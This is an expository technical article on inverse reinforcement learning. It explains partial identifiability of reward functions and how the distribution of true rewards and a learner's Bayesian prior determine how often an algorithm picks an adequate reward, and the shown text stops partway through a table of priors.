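# How the outcome of inverse reinforcement learning depends on the distribution of true reward functions

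## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and what behaviour leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each step the agent takes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the behaviour is given, and the algorithm searches for a reward function that accounts for it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) mention that its uses include studying animal behaviour and engineering tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can score. Revealed preference in economics is a closely related idea.

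Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised it and gave the first algorithms. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. This difficulty, which they called degeneracy, has occupied the field ever since. An algorithm that returns a single reward function must rely partly on something other than the data to choose it.

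### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function $\tau$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected discounted total reward of a policy, $J(\pi)$, ranks all policies from best to worst.

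In this example, a commuter starts at home and has two actions in every state. From home she can drive straight to the office, for a reward of 5, or go to a café, for a reward of 2. At the café she can leave promptly, for a reward of 4, or linger and miss a meeting, for a reward of −20. Both actions lead to the office, where every action has a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, driving straight to the office gives a discounted return of 5, and stopping briefly at the café gives $2 + 0.9 \times 4 = 5.6$.

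These two figures are values of the optimal Q-function, which records how much an action is worth if the agent acts perfectly from the next step on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(s',b)\Big).$$

The sum weights each possible next state $s'$ by its probability, and $b$ ranges over the actions open to the agent there.

In IRL, an agent has a true reward $R^*$ that nobody else can see, and her policy depends on it in some way. An observer sees the policy, usually knows $\tau$ and $\gamma$, and has to return a learned reward $R_H$ that resembles $R^*$ in the respects that matter. Most of the theory assumes that the observer has unlimited data and so knows the complete policy. This generous assumption makes the negative results stronger, because a finite sample of behaviour cannot reveal more than the whole policy does.

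### From a reward to a policy

To infer a reward from a policy, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is a rule $f$ that turns each reward function into a policy. Most of the literature uses one of three such rules.

Under *optimality*, the agent takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$. The commuter goes to the café every morning.

Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the agent makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often than cheap ones:

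$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The commuter picks the café on about 65% of mornings at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% at $\beta = 5$. Some papers call $\beta$ a temperature and others an inverse temperature.

Under *maximal causal entropy* (MCE), the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices spread out:

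$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The solution has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann rule, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, but it replaces $Q^*$ with a "soft" Q-function:

$$Q^S(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^S(s')\Big), \qquad V^S(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{b} e^{Q^S(s,b)/\alpha}.$$

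The last two models look alike but differ in how they treat the commuter's later choices. A Boltzmann-rational commuter may err in this morning's choice, but she values the café as though she were certain to leave it promptly. An MCE commuter places extra value on states that leave her some latitude in what to do next, and the café leaves her none because lingering there is ruinous. With $\alpha = 1$, the soft values are 11.24 for the direct drive and 11.21 for the café, so she takes the café route slightly less than half the time even though it is the better one. Skalse and Abate defend the MCE model on roughly these grounds, arguing that someone with limited reasoning ability may well avoid a plan that a single mistake would spoil, such as a train journey with tight connections.

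None of the three models is a serious account of human psychology. A mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the behaviour is called misspecification, and it causes separate problems. But even an observer with exactly the right model faces the problem that Ng and Russell encountered.

### What can change without showing

Given a behavioural model $f$, two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same *ambiguity class* if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, that is, if they produce the same policy. Even with unlimited data, an observer can identify only the class that contains the true reward. The literature calls this *partial identifiability*. The size of a class depends on which changes to a reward leave the policy unchanged.

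*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward forwards or backwards in time. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and set

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the café has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for going to the café rises from 2 to $2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$, and the reward for leaving it promptly falls from 4 to −6. The new rewards describe a person who strongly likes arriving at cafés and strongly dislikes leaving them, but the trip is still worth $11 + 0.9 \times (-6) = 5.6$. Along any path the potentials cancel, except the one at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case, with $\Phi(s) = c/(\gamma - 1)$ everywhere.

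*Redistribution over successor states* is any change to the reward function that preserves $\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R(s,a,S')]$ for every state and action. Suppose the commuter's direct drive is replaced by a bus that reaches the office with probability 0.8 and otherwise brings her back home. Her reward could be 5 for arriving and 0 for coming back, or 0 for arriving and 20 for coming back. The expected reward for boarding is 4 in both cases, and her decision depends only on this expectation, so her behaviour is the same. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

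*Optimality-preserving changes* are much looser. Consider a diner who chooses every day among soup, salad and stew, with rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Swap the last two, so that salad is worth 0 and stew 2. An optimal diner orders soup every day under either reward. The general definition lets one pick an arbitrary new value $\psi(s)$ for each state and then choose any $R_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\psi(S')] \le \psi(s),$$

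with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under $R_1$. For the diner, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\psi = 30$, the left-hand side is 30 for soup, 27 for salad and 29 for stew, so the swap passes. So would rewards of 1, −50 and 0.9, with $\psi = 10$.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which of these changes leave the policy unchanged under each model. Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies both determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. An optimal policy determines it only up to optimality-preserving changes, which include the other two kinds. These results are exact, meaning that each ambiguity class contains every reward that the corresponding changes can produce and no others.

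The Q-function averages over successor states, so redistributing reward among them without changing its expected value leaves the Q-function unchanged, along with any policy computed from it. Shaping changes the Q-function, but it lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$. This shift affects neither which actions have the highest Q-value nor the ratios of exponentiated Q-values, so policies computed from either are also unchanged.

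Multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves the order of all policies, since it scales every $J(\pi)$ by the same factor, but it can change noisy behaviour. At $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational diner with rewards 3, 2 and 0 for soup, salad and stew orders them about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. If the rewards are doubled, the shares become 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Doubling $\beta$ instead would have the same effect. An observer who assumes the wrong $\beta$ will therefore infer a rescaled reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

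| Change to the reward | Optimal actions | Ranking of policies | Boltzmann or MCE policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | same | same | same |
| Redistribution over successor states | same | same | same |
| Positive scaling | same | same | can change |
| Optimality-preserving changes beyond these | same | changes | changes |

The results for optimal behaviour assume that the agent uses every action tied for best, so that the observer learns the full set of optimal actions. Real agents may settle on one. A diner who always orders soup might be indifferent between soup and salad, and an observer who allows for that possibility cannot tell whether salad is also optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that under any other tie-breaking rule, the agent's policy does not determine even which policies are optimal. Trajectories can reveal even less than the policy, because an optimal agent may never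 visit some states, and the observer does not see what the agent would do there.

### A short history of the identifiability problem

Much of the early pessimism about IRL rests on ties of this sort. If the reward is constant, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this case and rescaling as sources of ambiguity, along with a less trivial one in which the observed behaviour is optimal under two different rewards. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that the constant-reward example has given people the false impression that no MDP is identifiable. The objection is sound, because under an entropy-based model a constant reward makes the agent choose every action with equal probability, so any uneven policy rules it out.

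Early characterisations covered special cases. Ng and Russell described the set of rewards that fit an optimal policy when the reward depends only on the state, and Dvijotham and Todorov did similar work in 2010 for a restricted family of MDPs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, then described all the rewards that lead to a given policy under entropy regularisation, the MCE setting. They also found that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing the same agent act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

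The commuter example shows why a second discount factor helps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, her original rewards and the shaped ones gave identical values. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the café trip is worth $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$ under the original rewards, which is less than the direct drive. Under the shaped rewards it is worth $11 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 8$, which is more than the direct drive. A single observation of her behaviour at $\gamma = 0.5$ would therefore show which of the two rewards she has.

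Extra observations do not always determine the reward, though. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which demonstrations from several experts are enough to identify it, but also proves that no number of experts is enough when the MDP contains exogenous variables.

Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and action but not on the successor state, so redistribution does not arise in their analysis. This loses nothing in a single fixed environment, because one can replace $R(s,a,s')$ with its average over successor states. But the average depends on $\tau$, so two rewards with the same average in one environment can have quite different averages in another. In the commuter example, if the bus were perfectly reliable, boarding would be worth 5 under one reward and 0 under the other. In later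 work, Skalse and his co-authors therefore keep the successor state in the reward.

### When a learned reward is good enough

An observer rarely needs $R^*$ itself, only a reward that agrees with $R^*$ for her intended uses. This agreement can be defined in several ways.

The weakest common standard requires $R_H$ and $R^*$ to have the same optimal policies. This is enough if an optimal policy will be computed and followed. A stricter standard requires them to rank all policies the same way. This matters whenever optimisation might stop short of the optimum, as it generally does in practice, because the outcome then depends on how suboptimal policies are ranked. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

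Both standards are all-or-nothing. For a graded measure, the plain distance between two lists of numbers is useless: a reward and its double can be far apart though they rank everything alike, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together and rank everything in opposite order. The *STARC distance* (from "standardised reward comparison") corrects for this. It strips out whatever shaping and redistribution could have added, by taking the shortest reward $c(R)$ that those changes can reach. It then rescales the result to length 1 and takes half the ordinary distance:

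$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

A reward that values all policies equally has $c(R) = 0$ and stays at zero. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. In the diner's case, $c$ just subtracts the average, and her two candidate rewards, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), are 0.65 apart.

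What recommends the measure is its link to regret, the loss from acting on the wrong reward. Suppose $R_H$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. Then, measured by the true reward, switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J^*(\pi) - \min_\pi J^*(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R^*,R_H)$$

for some constant $U$ that depends on the environment but not on the rewards. A matching lower bound guarantees that a large distance always permits a proportionally large loss for some pair of policies. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

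The distance also measures ambiguity. The diameter of an ambiguity class is the greatest distance between any two rewards in it. The *upper diameter* of a behavioural model is the diameter of its most ambiguous class, and the *lower diameter* is that of its least ambiguous class. If soup alone is best for an optimal diner, salad may be almost as good as soup and stew far worse, or the reverse. The distance between such rewards approaches 0.87, which is the upper diameter. If soup and salad tie for best, stew must come last, so only one ranking is possible and the lower diameter is 0.

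Under the Boltzmann and MCE models, both diameters are 0 in every environment. Ambiguity therefore does no harm if the observer correctly assumes one of these models and uses the learned reward in the environment where she learned it. For optimal behaviour, the upper diameter is greater than 0 in every environment except the most trivial one, which has a single state and two actions. Skalse and Abate expect it to be large usually, but they do not calculate it.

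### The same ambiguity, harmless and harmful

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish between using IRL to imitate a demonstrator, in which case the reward need not match her real intentions as long as it helps reproduce her behaviour, and using it to find out what she wants.

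A machine that imitates the diner can learn either of her two candidate rewards and still order soup correctly every day. But if the kitchen runs out of soup, a machine that has learned (3, 0, 2) when her true reward is (3, 2, 0) will order stew, the worst remaining option.

The commuter's case is more troubling, since it does not depend on optimal behaviour. Her shaped reward is indistinguishable from the true one under all three models, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the two are equivalent by every standard above. But a planner that uses the shaped reward and discounts at 0.5 recommends the café, when the direct drive is better under her true reward. This is a failure of *transfer*, the use of a learned reward under dynamics or discounting different from those under which it was learned. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a slight change can make such failures possible, whatever the true reward.

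A pair of rewards is a *counterexample* for some use if they produce the same behaviour but are not equivalent for that use. The diner's two rewards are a counterexample for anyone who needs the full ranking of dishes, and watching an optimal diner order soup for more days will not distinguish them. The algorithm will still return one reward function. Its *inductive bias* determines which one, and can be an explicit rule, a side effect of how the code searches, or, in a Bayesian method, a prior distribution over rewards. When several non-equivalent rewards fit the same behaviour, what determines whether the algorithm returns a good one?

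## How the distribution of true rewards sets the success rate

An agent's behaviour cannot show whether the reward that an algorithm picks from an ambiguity class is good enough for that agent. Across many agents, the pick is good enough a certain fraction of the time, and that fraction depends on which rewards agents tend to have. For example, if an algorithm assumes that soup-eaters prefer salad to stew, its success rate in a town depends on how many of the soup-eaters there have that preference.

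Skalse and Abate model the true reward $R^*$ as a random draw from a distribution $D$ over reward functions. The algorithm receives the policy $x = f(R^*)$ and returns a reward $R_H = I(x)$ that would produce the same policy, so $f(I(x)) = x$. The function $I$, which maps policies to rewards, is the algorithm's inductive bias. Skalse and Abate ask how likely $R_H$ is to be equivalent to $R^*$, or to lie within a given distance of it. They give a sufficient condition for this to be likely and leave sharper results to later work, but a short derivation from their definitions gives an exact formula.

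### A weighted sum over behaviours

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a reward drawn from $D$ produces policy $x$. Let $D(\cdot \mid x)$ be the distribution of true rewards among the agents who show that policy, and let $[R]$ be the set of rewards equivalent to $R$ for the intended use. The success rate of an inductive bias is then

$$S(I) = \sum_x P(x)\, D\big([I(x)] \mid x\big).$$

In words, take each behaviour in turn, find the share of the agents showing it whose true reward is equivalent to the one the algorithm returns, and weight that share by how common the behaviour is. The best achievable rate comes from returning, for each behaviour, a reward from the equivalence class with the largest share:

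$$S_{\max} = \sum_x P(x)\, \max_{E} D(E \mid x),$$

where $E$ ranges over the equivalence classes that overlap the ambiguity class of $x$. No algorithm that sees only the policy can beat this.

Randomising does not help either, because the success rate of a random guess is a weighted average of the shares, which cannot exceed the largest share. Suppose that 90% of soup-eaters prefer salad and 10% prefer stew. An algorithm that guesses salad 90% of the time, to match these proportions, is right with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, while one that always guesses salad is right with probability 0.9.

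If all the rewards in each ambiguity class are equivalent, the share is 1 whatever $D$ is. This happens when the observer correctly assumes Boltzmann or MCE behaviour and stays in the original environment. The distribution matters only when some ambiguity class contains rewards that are not equivalent. Under optimal behaviour, the sum has finitely many terms, one for each possible pattern of optimal actions. Noisy policies form a continuum, so an integral replaces the sum. If the behaviour comes from some other rule $g$, the formula still holds with $x = g(R^*)$, but the reward the algorithm returns may lie outside the set of rewards that could have produced the observed behaviour.

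### Three actions, with the favourite missing

An agent has three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and she always takes the best one. An observer sees her choose $a$ and infers a reward function, which someone then uses in a setting where $a$ is unavailable.

Only the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) fit the observation. Let $p$ be the probability under $D$ that $b$ is better than $c$, given that $a$ is best. A rule that always ranks $b$ above $c$ succeeds with probability $p$. When it fails, it recommends an action worth 0 when one worth 1 was available, so its expected regret is $1-p$. The opposite rule succeeds with probability $1-p$, so the best possible success rate is $\max(p, 1-p)$.

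| $p$ | Success of "$b$ above $c$" | Its expected regret | Best possible success | Rule that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | $b$ above $c$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $c$ above $b$ |

At $p = 0.1$ the rule usually fails, mostly because it picks the less likely option. The true rewards are as predictable as they are at $p = 0.9$, and the opposite rule would succeed nine times in ten. Because of the ambiguity, even the best rule sometimes fails unless $p$ is 0 or 1. The best rule's success rate is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where no rule does better than a coin toss.

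The overall success rate also includes agents with other favourites. Suppose 50% of a population likes $a$ best, 30% likes $b$ best and 20% likes $c$ best, and a rule correctly predicts the second choice for 90%, 60% and 50% of these groups. If each agent's favourite action goes missing, the overall success rate is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.73$. In a second population, where the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, the rule has the same success rate within each group but succeeds only 61% of the time overall.

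### Counting errors and weighing them

In the three-action example, every error is equally bad. When some errors are worse than others, the rule that is right most often may not have the lowest average loss. Suppose $a$ is far better than the other two actions, $b$ beats $c$ by 1 with probability 0.6, and $c$ beats $b$ by 5 with probability 0.4. Ranking $b$ above $c$ is right more often, but it loses $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ on average, while ranking $c$ above $b$ loses only $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$.

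*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that, for any weighting of the rewards in an ambiguity class, the policy that minimises average regret is the one that is optimal for the weighted mean reward. This holds because a policy's value is linear in the reward, and the value of the best policy under each candidate reward does not depend on which policy is chosen. In the example, the mean reward puts $c$ ahead of $b$ by 1.4, which is the difference between the two losses.

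Exact equivalence can also be too strict a test. Suppose an optimal diner chooses soup over salad and stew, and the true rewards for the three dishes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The learned reward must rank all policies, including random mixtures of dishes, as the true reward does. That ranking depends on the ratio of soup's lead over salad to its lead over stew, which can be any positive number. Each exact ranking therefore has probability zero, and every algorithm has a success rate of zero.

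The remedy is to count a learned reward as a success if it lies within a STARC distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one:

$$S_\varepsilon(I) = \sum_x P(x)\, D\big(d(R^*, I(x)) \le \varepsilon \mid x\big).$$

After standardisation, the diner's possible rewards lie on a circle, and those that put soup first are spread evenly over a third of it. A rule that returns the midpoint of this arc, where salad and stew are equally good, lands within 0.25 of the true reward 48% of the time and always lands within 0.5. A rule that returns a point near one end, where salad is almost as good as soup, lands within 0.25 only 24% of the time. The midpoint suits someone who wants a roughly correct ranking, but it can't help a waiter who has run out of soup choose between salad and stew.

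### What behaviour can show about the distribution

The distribution $D$ affects the success rate by determining both how often each behaviour occurs, $P(x)$, and how the true rewards are spread among agents who behave alike, $D(\cdot \mid x)$. Anyone who watches enough agents can estimate the frequencies by counting, but behaviour alone does not reveal the spread. For example, a town with $p = 0.9$ and a town with $p = 0.1$ can have the same proportions of people choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$. Records of their behaviour would then be statistically identical, even though the rule "$b$ above $c$" succeeds with nine in ten $a$-choosers in the first town and one in ten in the second.

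This limit holds no matter how many agents the observer watches or how long she watches each one. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, no estimator can tell apart two rewards that give the data the same distribution, so a better algorithm cannot remove the limit. The observer could learn $p$ by watching agents who choose $a$ on days when $a$ is unavailable, or by asking them, but either method requires a new kind of data.

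A uniform distribution over rewards does not always make every policy equally likely to be optimal. Lazzati and Metelli consider rewards drawn uniformly from a cube, with every entry between −1 and 1, and prove that in some environments one policy is optimal for a larger part of the cube than another.

The commuter, who can drive straight to the office or stop at a café, illustrates this. If her four rewards, for driving, going to the café, leaving promptly and lingering, are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as before, the café is the better route in about 62% of draws. The café leads to a second choice, and the better of two random rewards is $1/3$ on average, so the café is favoured even though all four rewards have the same distribution. Lazzati and Metelli construct other distributions that give every deterministic policy the same probability. But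 equal probabilities do not determine the spread within each class. In the three-action example, each favourite can have probability $1/3$ whatever the value of $p$.

### A learner with the wrong prior

A Bayesian algorithm begins with a prior distribution $Q$ over rewards and updates it on the behaviour it observes. This prior is an assumption built into the algorithm, and it may differ from $D$, the actual distribution of the agents' rewards. In ordinary statistics, enough data will usually correct a mistaken prior, but in IRL, data correct only part of it.

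Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, write the posterior probability of a set of rewards as the prior on that set, weighted by how probable each reward makes the observed actions, and divided by the same quantity for all rewards. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ produce the same policy, they make the observed actions equally probable, so

$$\frac{Q(R_1 \mid \text{data})}{Q(R_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{Q(R_1)}{Q(R_2)}.$$

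The odds between two rewards in the same ambiguity class are the same after a million observations as before the first.

A standard measure of how wrong $Q$ is makes it possible to separate the damage that data repair from the damage that they leave. Suppose that the learner states a probability for each possible reward and then pays a penalty of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the true one. This penalty is the *log-loss*. On average, a learner that uses $Q$ pays more than one that uses $D$, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, Q)$. By the chain rule for this divergence,

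$$\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P_D \,\|\, P_Q) + \sum_x P_D(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(D(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $P_D$ and $P_Q$ are the probabilities that $D$ and $Q$ give to each behaviour. The term before the plus sign measures errors between classes, such as expecting too few people to choose $a$. Once the learner has seen the policy, these errors no longer matter, because it knows which class it is in. The sum after the plus sign measures errors within classes, and the whole of it remains.

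With only a finite sample of behaviour, the excess is at least this sum. The sample depends on the reward only through the policy, so it can remove at most the between-class term.

In the three-action example, take $p = 0.9$ and a learner with an even prior between $b$ and $c$. Its excess loss for an agent who chooses $a$ is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats},$$

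a nat being the unit of information when logarithms are natural. It goes on paying this, on average, for every new $a$-chooser it meets. Other priors do better or worse:

| Probability $Q$ gives to "$b$ is better" | Learner's pick | Success rate | Excess log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $b$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | $b$ | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | coin toss | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | $c$ | 0.1 | 1.76 |

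A prior of 0.6 is quite inaccurate, but it doesn't reduce the number of correct decisions. For the success rate, it only matters whether the same equivalence class is most probable under both $Q$ and $D$. The exact probabilities matter when the learner acts on its confidence. If it asks the diner what she wants whenever it is less than 80% sure, the learner with a prior of 0.6 will ask every time, and the one with a prior of 0.1 will confidently bring the wrong dish.

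Under mild conditions, enough data removes the between-class errors. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a Bayesian IRL algorithm that learns from an agent's demonstrations together with other tasks whose rewards are already known. It proves that as both kinds of data grow without limit, the posterior puts almost all its weight on rewards that predict almost the same behaviour as the true reward. One condition is that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true reward, where distance is measured by predicted behaviour. If the prior rules out the right class, more data may never correct the error. The theorem guarantees convergence to the ambiguity class but does not establish how the posterior is spread within it.

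### The same limit in statistics

Statisticians and econometricians have long studied models in which data can only narrow a parameter down to a set of values, called the identified set or identification region. An ambiguity class is one example. Kline and Tamer (2016) state that the data contain no information about the parameter beyond this set. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, writes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" because, although a proper prior always makes the analysis possible, the posterior for some quantities is identical to the prior.

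A learner's opinion about $b$ and $c$ can still change. Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of the population like $a$, $b$ and $c$ best, and a fraction $p = 0.9$ of those who like $a$ best prefer $b$ to $c$. A learner that knows this starts with a probability of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.75$ that the agent prefers $b$ to $c$, and raises it to 0.9 after seeing the agent choose $a$. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes this kind of indirect learning, which occurs when the quantity that data do reveal limits the values that the hidden quantity can take. But the 0.9 was already in the prior. The learner found out which of its assumptions to apply, but got no evidence that the assumption was true.

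Gustafson, in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, treats the usefulness of a posterior over the identified set as a decision problem, because with unlimited data a non-Bayesian has only the set, while a Bayesian also has a distribution over it. In the three-action case in the table above, that distribution raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 if it favors the right rewards and lowers it to 0.1 if it favors the wrong ones.

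The learner's prior also affects what the learner regards as settled. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derives a large-sample approximation to posteriors in such models and uses it to compare Bayesian credible sets with frequentist confidence sets. In the three-action example, a confidence set must include both orders of $b$ and $c$, since the data exclude neither. A 95% credible set will drop one order if the prior gives the other a probability of 0.95. *On the behaviour of Bayesian credible intervals in partially identified models* (Gustafson, 2012) studies which true values such a set fails to cover even with unlimited data. Gustafson expects these to be values that fit the prior badly. If the learner's prior probability is 0.95 that $b$ ranks above $c$ and the true $p$ is 0.1, its 95% credible set misses the truth for nine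 in ten of the agents who choose $a$.

One way to avoid this is to put no prior inside the set. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) places the prior on choice probabilities, which the data determine, and converts the resulting posterior into one for the identified set. The analogue in IRL would be to place a prior over policies and have the algorithm report the whole ambiguity class. This would avoid unsupported assumptions about which reward in the class is true, but someone would still have to choose an action when those rewards favor different ones.

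Robust Bayesian methods assume less, replacing the single prior with a set of priors. If we assume only that $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, ranking $b$ first succeeds at least 60% of the time, but if $p$ could be anything, there is no guarantee. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows that these methods need care when a belief links several identified sets. In Lim's example, a policy's effect is equally likely to lie between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3, and the decision-maker believes that it is zero on average. If she learns from the data which interval is right and then assumes the worst within it, she plans for −3 in one case and 1 in the other. These average −1, which contradicts her initial belief.

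## How IRL algorithms choose among rewards that fit equally well

The inductive bias of Bayesian IRL is an explicit prior distribution over rewards. In most other IRL algorithms, the bias is implicit in a penalty term, a list of features or the starting point of a search. In each case, one can ask which distribution of true rewards would make the bias a good one.

### Bayesian IRL step by step

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior $Q(R)$ over reward functions that depend only on the state. The observer records states and actions $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_k,a_k)$ and assumes that the agent's policy stays the same over time, so that the actions are independent once the reward is fixed. Each action has the probability that the Boltzmann rule gives it, and Bayes' theorem then yields the posterior:

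$$Q(R \mid \text{data}) \propto Q(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q^*(s_i,b))}.$$

Here $\beta$ expresses the observer's confidence that the agent chooses well.

The denominator depends on the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant and drop it when they analyse their sampler. If a diner's meals are separate choices, rewards for soup, salad and stew of (3, 2, 0) and (4, 3, 1) produce the same behaviour. Without the denominator, at $\beta = 1$, every order would make the larger rewards look $e$ times more probable, and the data would seem to favour ever larger rewards. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the denominator out in full.

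No simple formula gives the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts at a random reward on a fine grid and computes the optimal policy there. It then picks a neighbouring grid point at random and checks whether the same policy is still optimal. If not, it updates the policy, which usually takes only a few rounds of a standard planning algorithm. The walk always moves to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Over a long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean. Two rewards in the same ambiguity class have equal likelihoods, so the prior alone determines how often the walk visits one relative to the other.

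Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for different kinds of problem.

| Prior | Density | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | constant between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ | no knowledge beyond the range |
| Gaussian | $\propto e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ | most states have negligible rewards |
| Laplace | $\propto e^{-\lvert r\rvert/2\sigma}$ | most states have negligible rewards |
| Beta | $\propto \left[\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\left(1-\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\right)\right]^{-1/2}$ | a few goals with high rewards, low rewards elsewhere |
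| Ising | $\propto \exp\left(-J\sum R(s)R(s') - H\sum R(s)\right)$ | neighbouring states have related rewards |

The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets, and its $J$ term sums over pairs of neighbouring states. Ramachandran and Amir use it for adventure games, where a state is a list of facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in one fact are neighbours, and they often have similar rewards. For example, whether the door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure. With the signs as written, a negative $J$ makes neighbouring states more likely to have rewards of the same sign.

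Under the other four priors, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. If each dish leads to its own state, swapping the rewards for salad and stew leaves the prior probability unchanged, so all four priors give a soup-eater an even chance of preferring salad to stew. In the earlier three-action example, this means assuming $p = 0.5$, and watching people choose $a$ will never correct this if $p$ is really 0.9.

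### One commuter under three priors

Independent priors give different answers when an earlier reward can stand in for a later one. Take the commuter again, but without the option of lingering at the café, and suppose that the observer knows the direct drive is worth 5. At $\beta = 1$ the commuter chooses the café on about 65% of mornings, which shows that this route is worth 0.6 more than the drive. If $x$ is her reward for going to the café and $y$ her reward for leaving it, then

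$$x + 0.9y = 5.6.$$

Every point on this line fits her behaviour perfectly. The true values are $x = 2$ and $y = 4$.

| Prior on $x$ and $y$ | Most probable $(x, y)$ | Mean $(x, y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | a tie along the whole line | (3.3, 2.6) |
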